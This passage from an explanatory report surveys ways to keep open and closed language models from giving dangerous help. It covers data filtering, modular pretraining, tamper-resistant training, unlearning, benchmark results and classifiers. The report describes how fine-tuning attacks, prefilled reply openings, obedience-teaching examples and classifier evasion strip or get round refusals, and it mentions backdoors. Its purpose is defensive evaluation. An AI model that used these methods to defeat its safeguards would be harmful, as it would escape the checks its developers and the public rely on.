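These models were small by current standards and had no chatbot post-training. The team stopped once the unfiltered model scored about 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio test, whereas some open-weight models from 2026 score over 80%. O'Brien has separately warned that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution. O'Brien thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't keep working as models improve, because developers also need to stop models from reasoning about dangerous material that someone supplies.

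### Why filtering did so little for gpt-oss

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. Besides reusing GPT-4o's filters, the company cut several biology datasets to about half their size. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that scored about the same on general tests but whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The researchers trained both models to stop refusing, so that the comparison would measure knowledge. They expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict.

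This is weaker evidence against filtering than it seems. The comparison mainly tested the effect of halving some datasets, and a model can learn a great deal from the other half. The two models also differed in other ways. *Deep Ignorance* compared models that differed only in their data, and it removed every document its word list caught. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effect of filtering may depend on how developers do it, but they note that developers rarely report in published model descriptions how much data a filter removed. Still, gpt-oss is far larger than the *Deep Ignorance* models, and OpenAI's result suggests that removing only some of the data may achieve very little in a capable model.

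Anthropic had modest success with a more complete filter. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models, one on all the text and one without the documents that a classifier judged useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. Its scores on code, prose and general knowledge did not fall significantly. However, even the unfiltered model knew little about the subject, and the team did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

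### Filtering individual words

Removing whole documents is crude, because a developer who removes a long article over one dangerous paragraph also loses the rest of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping related subjects such as biology. A classifier labelled every token from its context, since a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security.

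In one version, the model read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In symbols, its training loss was:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, *x*₍<ₜ₎ is the text before it, and *p* is the probability the model gives that token. The mask *m*ₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, so medical tokens add nothing to the loss. A stricter version also replaced each medical token in the model's input with a blank marker.

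The strict version worked far better than removing documents. On medical text, Rathi and Radford's largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew from 61 million weights to 1.8 billion. They caution that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses or from documents it finds by searching.

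Filtering's advantage under fine-tuning also depended on the kind of filtering. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make each model match an unfiltered one. They compared the filtered models with one treated by RMU, a method that tries to remove knowledge after training. Undoing the strict token filter took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. Document filtering had a much larger lead in *Deep Ignorance*, but the measures differ, since predicting medical text is not the same as answering questions about it.

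When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious, but the model then gets worse at other tasks.

### Confining dangerous knowledge to removable parts

Another approach lets the model learn the material but controls where in the network it is stored. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the basic idea. When the training text is about a dangerous subject, the developer blocks gradient updates to most of the network, so the model can store what it learns only in the part that still gets updates. The developer can delete that part later.

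In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) applied a version of this to Wikipedia's biology articles. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology, and articles labelled as biology could change only those weights. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. Most of the text had no label and trained the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

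The main advantage of this method is that it can work even when some labels are missing. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish children's stories, with 144 million tokens of the Spanish left unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If they had used a data filter instead, the model would have trained normally on all the unlabelled Spanish.

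In the Wikipedia experiment, restoring the model's biology knowledge took 350 steps of fine-tuning with this method, the same number as with a strict data filter, compared with 50 with RMU. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%. However, the largest model in the study had only 254 million weights.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each of several subjects its own removable module. Their method, GRAM, computes the output of part of each layer as:

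$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

The input *h*_in goes to a large general module *E*₁, which is always on, and to the smaller modules *E*₂ to *E*_N. Each switch *m*ᵢ is 1 if the developer keeps that module and 0 if not. The team used four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. One training run therefore gives 16 combinations, whereas filtering requires a new run for each.

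GRAM closely matched data filtering in models of 50 million to 5 billion weights, and did better than filtering when half the training text had no labels. In that case, filtered models predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training, while GRAM models did only as well as an ordinary model after 60%. Part of that remaining ability is general skill with language. The test of whether fine-tuning could restore a subject was mild, using about half a million tokens, around 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so.

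Developers must choose all these methods before pretraining starts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, a method meant to do something similar with a finished model. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. It copies the experts whose selection rates differ most between hazardous and ordinary text, and adds the copies to the model as new experts. Further training steers hazardous text to the new experts and ordinary text to the old ones. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses a light round of RMU to clean up what remains.

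The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy for three open-weight models, before and after ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens. Chance is 25%.

| Model | Original | REX, before | REX, after | RMU, before | RMU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

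The "after" columns make REX look better than they should. Jin and colleagues put the hazardous experts back during fine-tuning to absorb anything related to the subject, then deleted them again. A developer preparing a release can do that, but someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so these results don't show how well it would resist further training. The fine-tuning text also wasn't meant to restore the biology knowledge.

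REX also slightly increases the number of parties that can choose a model without dangerous knowledge, because a host with the weights and enough computing power could apply it to a model someone else pretrained. That would protect the host's own service but would not stop anyone from downloading the original model.

### Facts are easier to leave out than habits or skills

Filtering has worked best on precise knowledge that appears in only a small share of documents. A model can't easily guess the details of an unusual laboratory method it has never read about. Toxic language is different because a model can assemble an insult from words and attitudes found throughout ordinary text. Willingness to help with a harmful request doesn't depend on any particular document either. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content. These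 models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data.

Some models trained without toxic text were easier to attack with prompts, according to studies cited by O'Brien and colleagues, perhaps because they had seen too few examples to recognise what they should avoid. Rathi and Radford did not have this problem when they filtered out medical text. After refusal training, their model with the strict token filter refused health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. They think the model only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than judging whether familiar words are toxic. The model trained with a document filter did much worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

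A subject can also be too narrow to filter. Casper and colleagues think the evidence so far favours removing whole scientific or engineering fields over niche topics. A model may work out a missing topic from what it knows about neighbouring ones. But removing a whole field also removes useful knowledge. When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology, scores on a general knowledge test fell, and 57–75% of the fall came from ten biology and health subjects that made up 15% of the questions.

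Computer security is harder still, because finding a flaw in a program to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defence. REX cut Qwen3.5's score on multiple-choice security questions from 57.6% to 28.2%, and GRAM made models worse at predicting security papers. Neither result shows that a model that still writes good code would be unable to attack software. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to cleanly separate harmful abilities from useful ones where they overlap heavily.

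### What a closed developer gains, and what a mistake costs

The developer of a closed model can also use filters and account rules, so a gap in the model's knowledge is a second line of defence. Someone who gets past the other safeguards with a jailbreak, or steals the weights, can extract less dangerous information. O'Brien and colleagues add that resistance to many kinds of tampering is good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability and isn't merely suppressing it. A developer could use that evidence to argue that a model is safe to deploy.

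The weakness with supplied documents is also easier to manage on a closed service, where the provider runs the search tool and can check what it returns. O'Brien and colleagues suggest making use of this weakness by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and vetted users a fully capable one. The developer could make the second model by training the filtered one further on the missing text, without pretraining twice.

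A provider may learn that a pretraining filter has failed only after months of training, whereas it can adjust a classifier that checks live requests at any time. Testing the filter alone is not a reliable way to predict how well it will work in training. Chen and colleagues found that a classifier built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of six at sorting artificial examples of harmful and harmless text. When they added it as a second check on their chosen filter, the trained model did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained with no filtering.

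They found this out by training medium-sized models. In a full-sized model, the same error could mean repeating all of pretraining. If a developer removes too much material, it can teach the model what is missing later, but dangerous knowledge is very hard to take out once the model has learned it. If the developer has already published the weights, retraining won't change the copies that people have downloaded.

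## Do trained-in safeguards survive fine-tuning?

In the biology experiments, about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning largely failed to teach the models what filtering had left out. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of examples. Most developers rely instead on refusals taught in post-training, which usually fail much sooner and can fail even when nobody is attacking the model.

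### Why a little further training undoes refusal

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 or fewer harmful requests with compliant answers. The models then complied with nearly any harmful request, including requests not in the examples. Ten examples were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whereas developers use thousands or millions to train refusals in. The ten-example fine-tuning cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own service.

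Ordinary fine-tuning looks for the change in the weights that solves:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_i -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here θ is the finished model's weights and Δθ is the change to them. For each example *i*, *p* is the probability that the model gives the answer *a*ᵢ to the user's message *u*ᵢ under the system prompt *s*ᵢ. Training lowers the sum by making the supplied answers more probable, and no term in the formula rewards the model for still refusing the requests it refused before.

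Refusals are also easy to remove by fine-tuning because they depend heavily on how a reply begins. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), the differences between a safety-trained model and its base model fade as the reply gets longer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) also describes almost all of the difference in current models as being in the first few tokens. Fine-tuning therefore has little to change, because once the model tends to open with agreement, the rest of the answer follows much as it would have in the base model. Attackers can exploit the same weakness without any training by writing the opening words of the reply themselves.

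Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on popular public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, and the models became more willing to answer harmful requests, though less so than after an attack. One possible reason is that a network tends to forget earlier training that the new data don't reinforce. Another is that training a model to be as helpful as possible conflicts with training it to refuse. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for high-school students and relies on the original safety training without checking whether it still works.

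Fine-tuning is the most studied form of tampering. Casper and colleagues list others that can weaken safeguards, including removing some of the weights, merging two models, and storing the weights at lower precision. Many people lower the precision simply to run a model on a cheaper computer.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Adversarial training searches for prompts that defeat the current model and trains on them. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the same idea to changes in the weights. Their method, TAR (short for tampering attack resistance), repeatedly fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, then adjusts the original weights so that the attack would have achieved less. Its objective is:

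$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack} \sim \mathcal{A}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\, D_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\, D_{\text{retain}})$$

Here, attack(θ) is the model's weights after an attacker has fine-tuned it, and 𝔼 is the average over attacks drawn from a set 𝒜. The tamper-resistance loss 𝓛_TR measures how unsafe the attacked model is on a set of hazardous texts, *D*_TR. The retain loss 𝓛_retain measures how much worse the unattacked model has become on ordinary text, *D*_retain. It combines the usual prediction error with the distance between the model's activations and its activations before tamper-resistance training. The two λ values set how much each loss counts.

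Training starts from a model with a simple safeguard, which makes its activations on hazardous text resemble random numbers. An outer loop then repeats the following steps 750 times:

1. An inner loop fine-tunes the model for 64 steps on data that an attacker might use.
2. At points along that path, the algorithm measures 𝓛_TR on the attacked weights and computes its gradient.
3. The algorithm restores the weights from before the attack and adjusts them using this gradient together with the gradient of the retain loss.

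Computing the exact gradient would require tracing how a small change in the original weights alters every step of the attack. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

The choice of 𝓛_TR made a large difference. An earlier method tried to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to produce a huge error in the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They had more success maximising entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

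$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

TAR trains the model so that, even after an attack, its predictions about hazardous text have high entropy, meaning that they stay close to an even spread. With four possible tokens, for example, entropy is 1.39 if each has a probability of 25%, and 0.17 if one has 97% and the others 1% each. For refusals, where the model should still write fluent text, the loss instead rewards the attacked model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

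The researchers applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight high-end graphics processors. The full run simulated a 64-step attack before each of its 750 updates, for a total of 48,000 attack steps. The table compares TAR with RMU, an unlearning method that does not account for fine-tuning. It gives accuracy on the WMDP questions, with post-attack accuracy averaged over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. Random guessing would score 25%. The last two columns give accuracy on general knowledge before any attack.

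| Subject | No defence | RMU, before attack | RMU, after attack | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

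RMU's effect almost disappeared under attack, while most of TAR's remained. But TAR reduced general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which few developers would accept in a model they want people to use. Giving the tamper-resistance loss a quarter of the weight shrank the biology model's drop in general knowledge from 12.6 points to 4.8, but raised its accuracy after attack from 35.2% to 39.9%.

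TAR also protected best against attacks like those in its training. One two-stage attack brought biology accuracy back to 58.7%. After the researchers added a short version of it to the training set, the same attack reached only 29.7%. This is encouraging if a developer can anticipate the main attacks, but anyone who downloads the model can choose one the developer left out.

The results for refusals were much weaker. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against ordinary Llama. Chat quality fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Circuit breakers, which do well against many jailbreak prompts, did worse than ordinary refusal training, with jailbreaks succeeding 84.8% of the time.

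Legitimate users could still fine-tune a TAR model on a harmless subject. Training on economics texts raised the biology-protected model's economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and barely changed its score on hazardous biology. However, if hazardous text got into a user's data, the model could lose general ability as well. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that this could make the method harder to use.

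### Unlearning, then copying into a fresh network

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a particular ability from a finished model. The developer needs a "forget set" of examples of the unwanted ability and a "retain set" of examples of everything else. The simplest method, gradient difference, minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

One unlearning method trains the model to predict worse on a forget set while still predicting well on text it should retain. MaxEnt instead pushes the model's predictions on the forget set towards an even spread across all possible tokens. RMU changes the model's internal activations, pushing those for hazardous text in a random direction and keeping those for other text in place.

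All three can make a model appear not to know a subject. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that behaves as if it had perfectly unlearned an ability has actually lost it. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model regained the language much faster than the oracle learned it. The bilingual model had stopped producing Korean but had kept much of what it needed to do so. They got the same result with arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills.

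They also trained a third network, starting from random weights, to reproduce the oracle's outputs. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did, because it had no leftover knowledge of its own and copying passed on only what the oracle's outputs contained. Many developers already use this method, called distillation, to make small, cheap models from large ones.

A developer has no oracle to copy in practice, because producing one would mean training on perfectly filtered data. Lee and colleagues replaced it with a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning. The student learns to minimise the difference between its own predictions and the teacher's:

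$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_v p_{\text{teacher}}(v) \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{p_{\text{student}}(v)}$$

The sum runs over the possible next tokens *v* and is zero when the two models agree exactly. The students relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Results were worse when the teacher was poor. In the arithmetic test, accuracy on the skills to be kept fell to 62% with RMU, compared with 80% with MaxEnt, and the RMU student was less resistant to relearning.

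Training a student from nothing costs a great deal, so the researchers developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

θ_suppressed is the weights after unlearning, *N* is random noise, β scales the noise, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old network to destroy. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.3 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.218. The unlearned model, as it was before the damage, then serves as the teacher. A larger α gives more resistance but requires more distillation. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computation, and the developer had to label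 only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

Those results come from models with about 100 million weights and cleanly separated skills. Results were less clear when UNDO was used to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from Gemma-2-2B. It made the unlearning harder to reverse, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. A developer with the full data and enough computing power could check this, and one that already plans to distil a smaller model could add unlearning beforehand with little extra computation.

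### Twenty-one models under nine kinds of tampering

Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against tampering but have tested them with different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, KDD 2026) puts models and defences through the same tests.

The tests covered 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, each released by the researchers who developed its defence. The defences were TAR, circuit breakers, latent adversarial training, CRL (an extension of circuit breakers) and ReFAT, which simulates during training an attack that removes the model's internal signal for refusing.

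Two of the nine kinds of tampering used harmless data, one by changing all the weights (full fine-tuning) and the other with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of additional weights. Three more used harmful data, with full fine-tuning, LoRA, or text in several languages. Another three combined harmful data with jailbreak-style prompts, a technique called jailbreak-tuning. The last altered the model's internal representations as it ran, without changing the weights.

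The result of fine-tuning depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, so an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack. A judge model scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how far they complied and how specific and convincing they were. The researchers then selected the most harmful result among those where the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, had fallen by no more than 10% of its original value. Without this limit, the search could pick a model too damaged to be useful. Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18% when the search considered harmfulness alone.

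Worst-case harmfulness was above 0.74 for every model, including the five with added defences, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Ordinary full fine-tuning and LoRA averaged 0.82 and 0.81, so an attacker hardly needs a sophisticated method.

TAR had the best worst-case result of the defended models, 0.12 below undefended Llama's 0.88. But it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for undefended Llama. Around 8 points of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. CRL did not protect against malicious attacks, but it reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. A typical user would probably see less harm than these two averages suggest, because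 the search picked the most damaging settings.

The team also applied seven defences to three models. Under malicious attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, Booster, CRL and two other defences left harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended score. Two more defences reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to 7–9%, and attackers could still make these models harmful. TAR lowered average harmfulness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

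Post-training did not have a consistent effect either. After tampering, post-trained Qwen3 models were generally a little less harmful than their base versions, but post-trained Llama 3 models were generally more harmful. Post-training seemed to make the Llama 3 models' replies better written, which made them more useful for harmful requests as well.

These tests can't show that a tampered model would give correct instructions for a weapon, because the judge scored how convincing replies were and MMLU-Pro measures general ability. They also covered only refusal, so they don't apply to models that never learned the dangerous material. Model size is a smaller concern because, in a shorter set of tests, one attack with 64 harmful examples brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to a score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion weights.

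### Thousands of steps or several hundred?

Casper and colleagues found that developers often report that their defences resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the longest resistance outside testers had confirmed was several hundred fine-tuning steps. Models with defences that lasted even that long tended to lose a lot of general knowledge and fluency.

TAR shows how such a gap can arise. Its first version, in August 2024, claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran three of the original attacks five times each with the official code, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples. That change was enough for some attacks to succeed.

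Tamirisa and colleagues found a software fault that had overridden their chosen seeds, so their test attacks presented examples only in orders that TAR had already been trained against. After they corrected the fault, resistance was consistent across runs for 500 steps but varied at 1,000. They also found that their retain set had contained a lot of hazardous material, which had left the model open to attack by prompting. This weakness disappeared after they cleaned the data and retrained the models. The results in the table above come from the corrected version.

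RepNoise, the defence in *Representation Noising* (2024), had similar problems. It pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise, and was supposed to keep the model refusing more than 90% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times at each of several learning rates. At two of those rates, the worst run left the model almost as harmful as an undefended one. In the RepNoise paper's appendix, the defence withstood three passes through the data with one random seed but failed on the first pass with another, so an attacker can try again with a new seed.

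Qi and colleagues also changed the fine-tuning software and slightly altered the settings and test prompts, and any of these changes could reverse a result. They recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a defence covers, as manufacturers do with safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Such a claim would be credible for TAR at 500 steps, but it would not show that a released model is safe, because Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

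### Why resistance wears off

Errors in testing explain only part of the problem. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to a correctly built defence when the attacker keeps training the model. It reviews 15 defences and finds that each protects against a limited version of the attacker.

One group makes refusals stable under small changes to the weights or activations. Its general form is:

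$$\min_{\theta}\ \Big[\lambda\, C(\theta) + \max_{\delta \in \Delta} A(\theta + \delta)\Big]$$

*A* is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers ordinary ones well, *C* measures its errors on ordinary tasks, and λ sets how much *C* counts. The maximum is taken over weight changes δ in a permitted set Δ, so training prepares the model for the worst of them. The developer has to fix Δ before release, but an attacker can keep fine-tuning until the change to the weights falls outside it.

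TAR and Booster are among the methods that simulate an attack, which has to be much shorter than a real one to limit the compute required. RepNoise tries to remove useful information from the activations, but it can only work on the activations the model has when the developer applies it. The remaining methods train the model so that learning harmful answers damages its general ability. SDD, for instance, teaches a model to respond to harmful requests with fluent answers on unrelated subjects, in the hope that undoing this will also damage its ability to follow instructions. Further training can break the link between learning harmful answers and losing general ability too.

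*Safety Anchor* (2026) gives a related explanation. A network has so many weights that many different combinations of them produce the same behaviour. If a defence blocks one set of weight changes that would restore harmful answers, fine-tuning can still restore them through a different set.

Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defences on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes (3,375 steps) at three learning rates. They measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each run.

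Harmfulness ended higher than at release in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372 on the same 0-to-1 scale. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B ended between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended model reached 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose within the first pass through the data, over about the same period of training as in the undefended model, so many of the defences did not delay the rise much.

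"Higher than at release" can mean a small change, since the smallest increase was only 0.022. The defence VAA kept harmfulness on the Zephyr model at or below 0.069 throughout. VAA trains the model to be stable under small changes and emphasises the safety examples it handles worst. But the defended Zephyr started with a score of 0.425 on general tasks, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary version. On Qwen3 with VAA, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 while general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, which an attacker might count as a failure.

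The study used one dataset and one random seed per run, and it didn't test the group of defences that includes RepNoise. Even so, defences probably can't avoid an asymmetry, because the developer must finish before release, while the attacker decides afterwards how long to train. A developer might do better by making an attack damage the model than by trying to block it, but traps designed to do this have not worked reliably in tests so far.

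### When the provider runs the fine-tuning

A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through an API has much less freedom, because the provider runs the training. In the 2023 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only training setting the customer could choose was the number of passes through the data. *Antibody* (2026) describes a provider that receives a dataset in which an unknown percentage of examples is harmful, by design or by accident, and the rest belong to a legitimate task. The provider wants the model to learn the task without learning from the harmful examples.

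The most obvious step is to screen the data before training with a classifier, which can catch openly harmful examples such as those in the first attack by Qi and colleagues. But their second attack used ten hand-written examples that had no toxic content and taught the model to put obedience first. Both Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo then complied with almost any harmful request. A stricter screen would not easily solve this, because most legitimate customers also upload harmless-looking instructions and answers. Casper and colleagues still list detecting disguised harmful data as an open problem.

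The provider can also add its own safety examples to the customer's data. The model then continues to train on refusals, so this should help most with accidental forgetting. It is less certain to work against a customer who is deliberately training the model to comply, because the customer's examples counteract the provider's. Adding too many refusals could also make the model worse at the customer's real task. *Antibody* instead gives the customer's examples different weights during training so that harmful ones have less influence.

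Another option is to limit how fine-tuning changes the model. *Safety Anchor* describes methods that keep the weights close to their original values, resist movement in directions associated with harmful training, or stop the activations drifting too far. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* proposes protecting the first tokens of the reply, because refusals are concentrated there. Anyone who holds the weights can ignore these limits. A provider can enforce them on every fine-tuning job run on its servers, but training within the limits may still produce harmful behaviour.

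The provider can also strengthen the model before offering it for fine-tuning, using defences already tried on open-weight models. These may work better here because the provider can cap the length of a job and screen out most of the harmful data. Hossain and colleagues tested a weak attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples. After they tuned Booster's settings for this attack, harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Under a full-strength attack, harmfulness still ended at 0.82 or higher with every tuned defence. A defence that is close to useless in a downloaded model could therefore be worthwhile on a fine-tuning service, at least for some models.

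The provider can test a fine-tuned model before releasing it to the customer. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) proposes using a language-model agent for this. The agent inspects the training data, questions the model from before and after fine-tuning, and judges whether the customer was trying to corrupt it. Comparing the two versions can reveal a change in behaviour that no single training example would suggest. The main weakness is that the tests could miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Qi and colleagues raised this problem in 2023.

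If a fine-tuned model fails its test, the provider can try to repair it with more safety training or by editing the weights. *Safety Anchor* reports that such repairs often miss some of the harmful behaviour because it is spread widely through the network. More simply, the provider can refuse to serve the fine-tuned model, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do.

Finally, the provider can keep its safety classifiers running around the fine-tuned model. They are separate models, so the customer's training doesn't alter them, and they can block a harmful answer even when the fine-tuned model no longer refuses. Anthropic's classifiers stopped most of the jailbreak attempts that the model had failed to refuse, which suggests they might help protect a model that has lost its refusals, though that test did not involve fine-tuned models. A customer might also train a model to phrase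 harmful answers in ways that a classifier doesn't recognise. Activation probes could become less reliable too, since fine-tuning may change the activations they were trained on.

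## What can the provider of a closed model run around it?

Because a closed model runs only on its provider's servers, the provider can add safety classifiers and activation probes that users can't remove. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published detailed accounts of how these checks work, how often they fail and how much compute they use.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues introduced in January 2025, are named after a constitution, a plain-English list of what the guarded model may and may not help with. On chemical weapons, for example, the list allows explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, but forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them or scaling up their production. The allowed categories are meant to limit false positives, since without them a classifier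 could learn to treat any mention of chemistry as a warning sign.

The developer then turns the list into training examples. A "helpful-only" language model, trained to be helpful but not to refuse, writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model discards any refusals. To get more examples, the developer translates and paraphrases these and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. Given descriptions of jailbreaking techniques, the helpful-only model also writes new attacks, some very long or spread over several turns. Contractors supply ordinary requests as further harmless examples.

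Fine-tuning a language model on these examples produces a classifier. This inference-time defence therefore involves a lot of training, but of a separate model, and the guarded model's weights don't change. If a new threat appears, the developer can add a category to the list, generate new examples and retrain only the classifier. Companies that can't do this themselves can use ready-made guard models. A developer can also skip the training and instruct a general model to act as a classifier. When Sharma and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it caught fewer jailbreaks, blocked more harmless requests and cost more to run than a trained classifier.

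### Stopping a reply midway

Sharma and colleagues' system has an input classifier, which reads the user's message before the model answers, and an output classifier. The input classifier learns to block openly harmful requests and attempts to agree on a code with the model, since a coded reply might look innocent to anyone who hasn't read the request.

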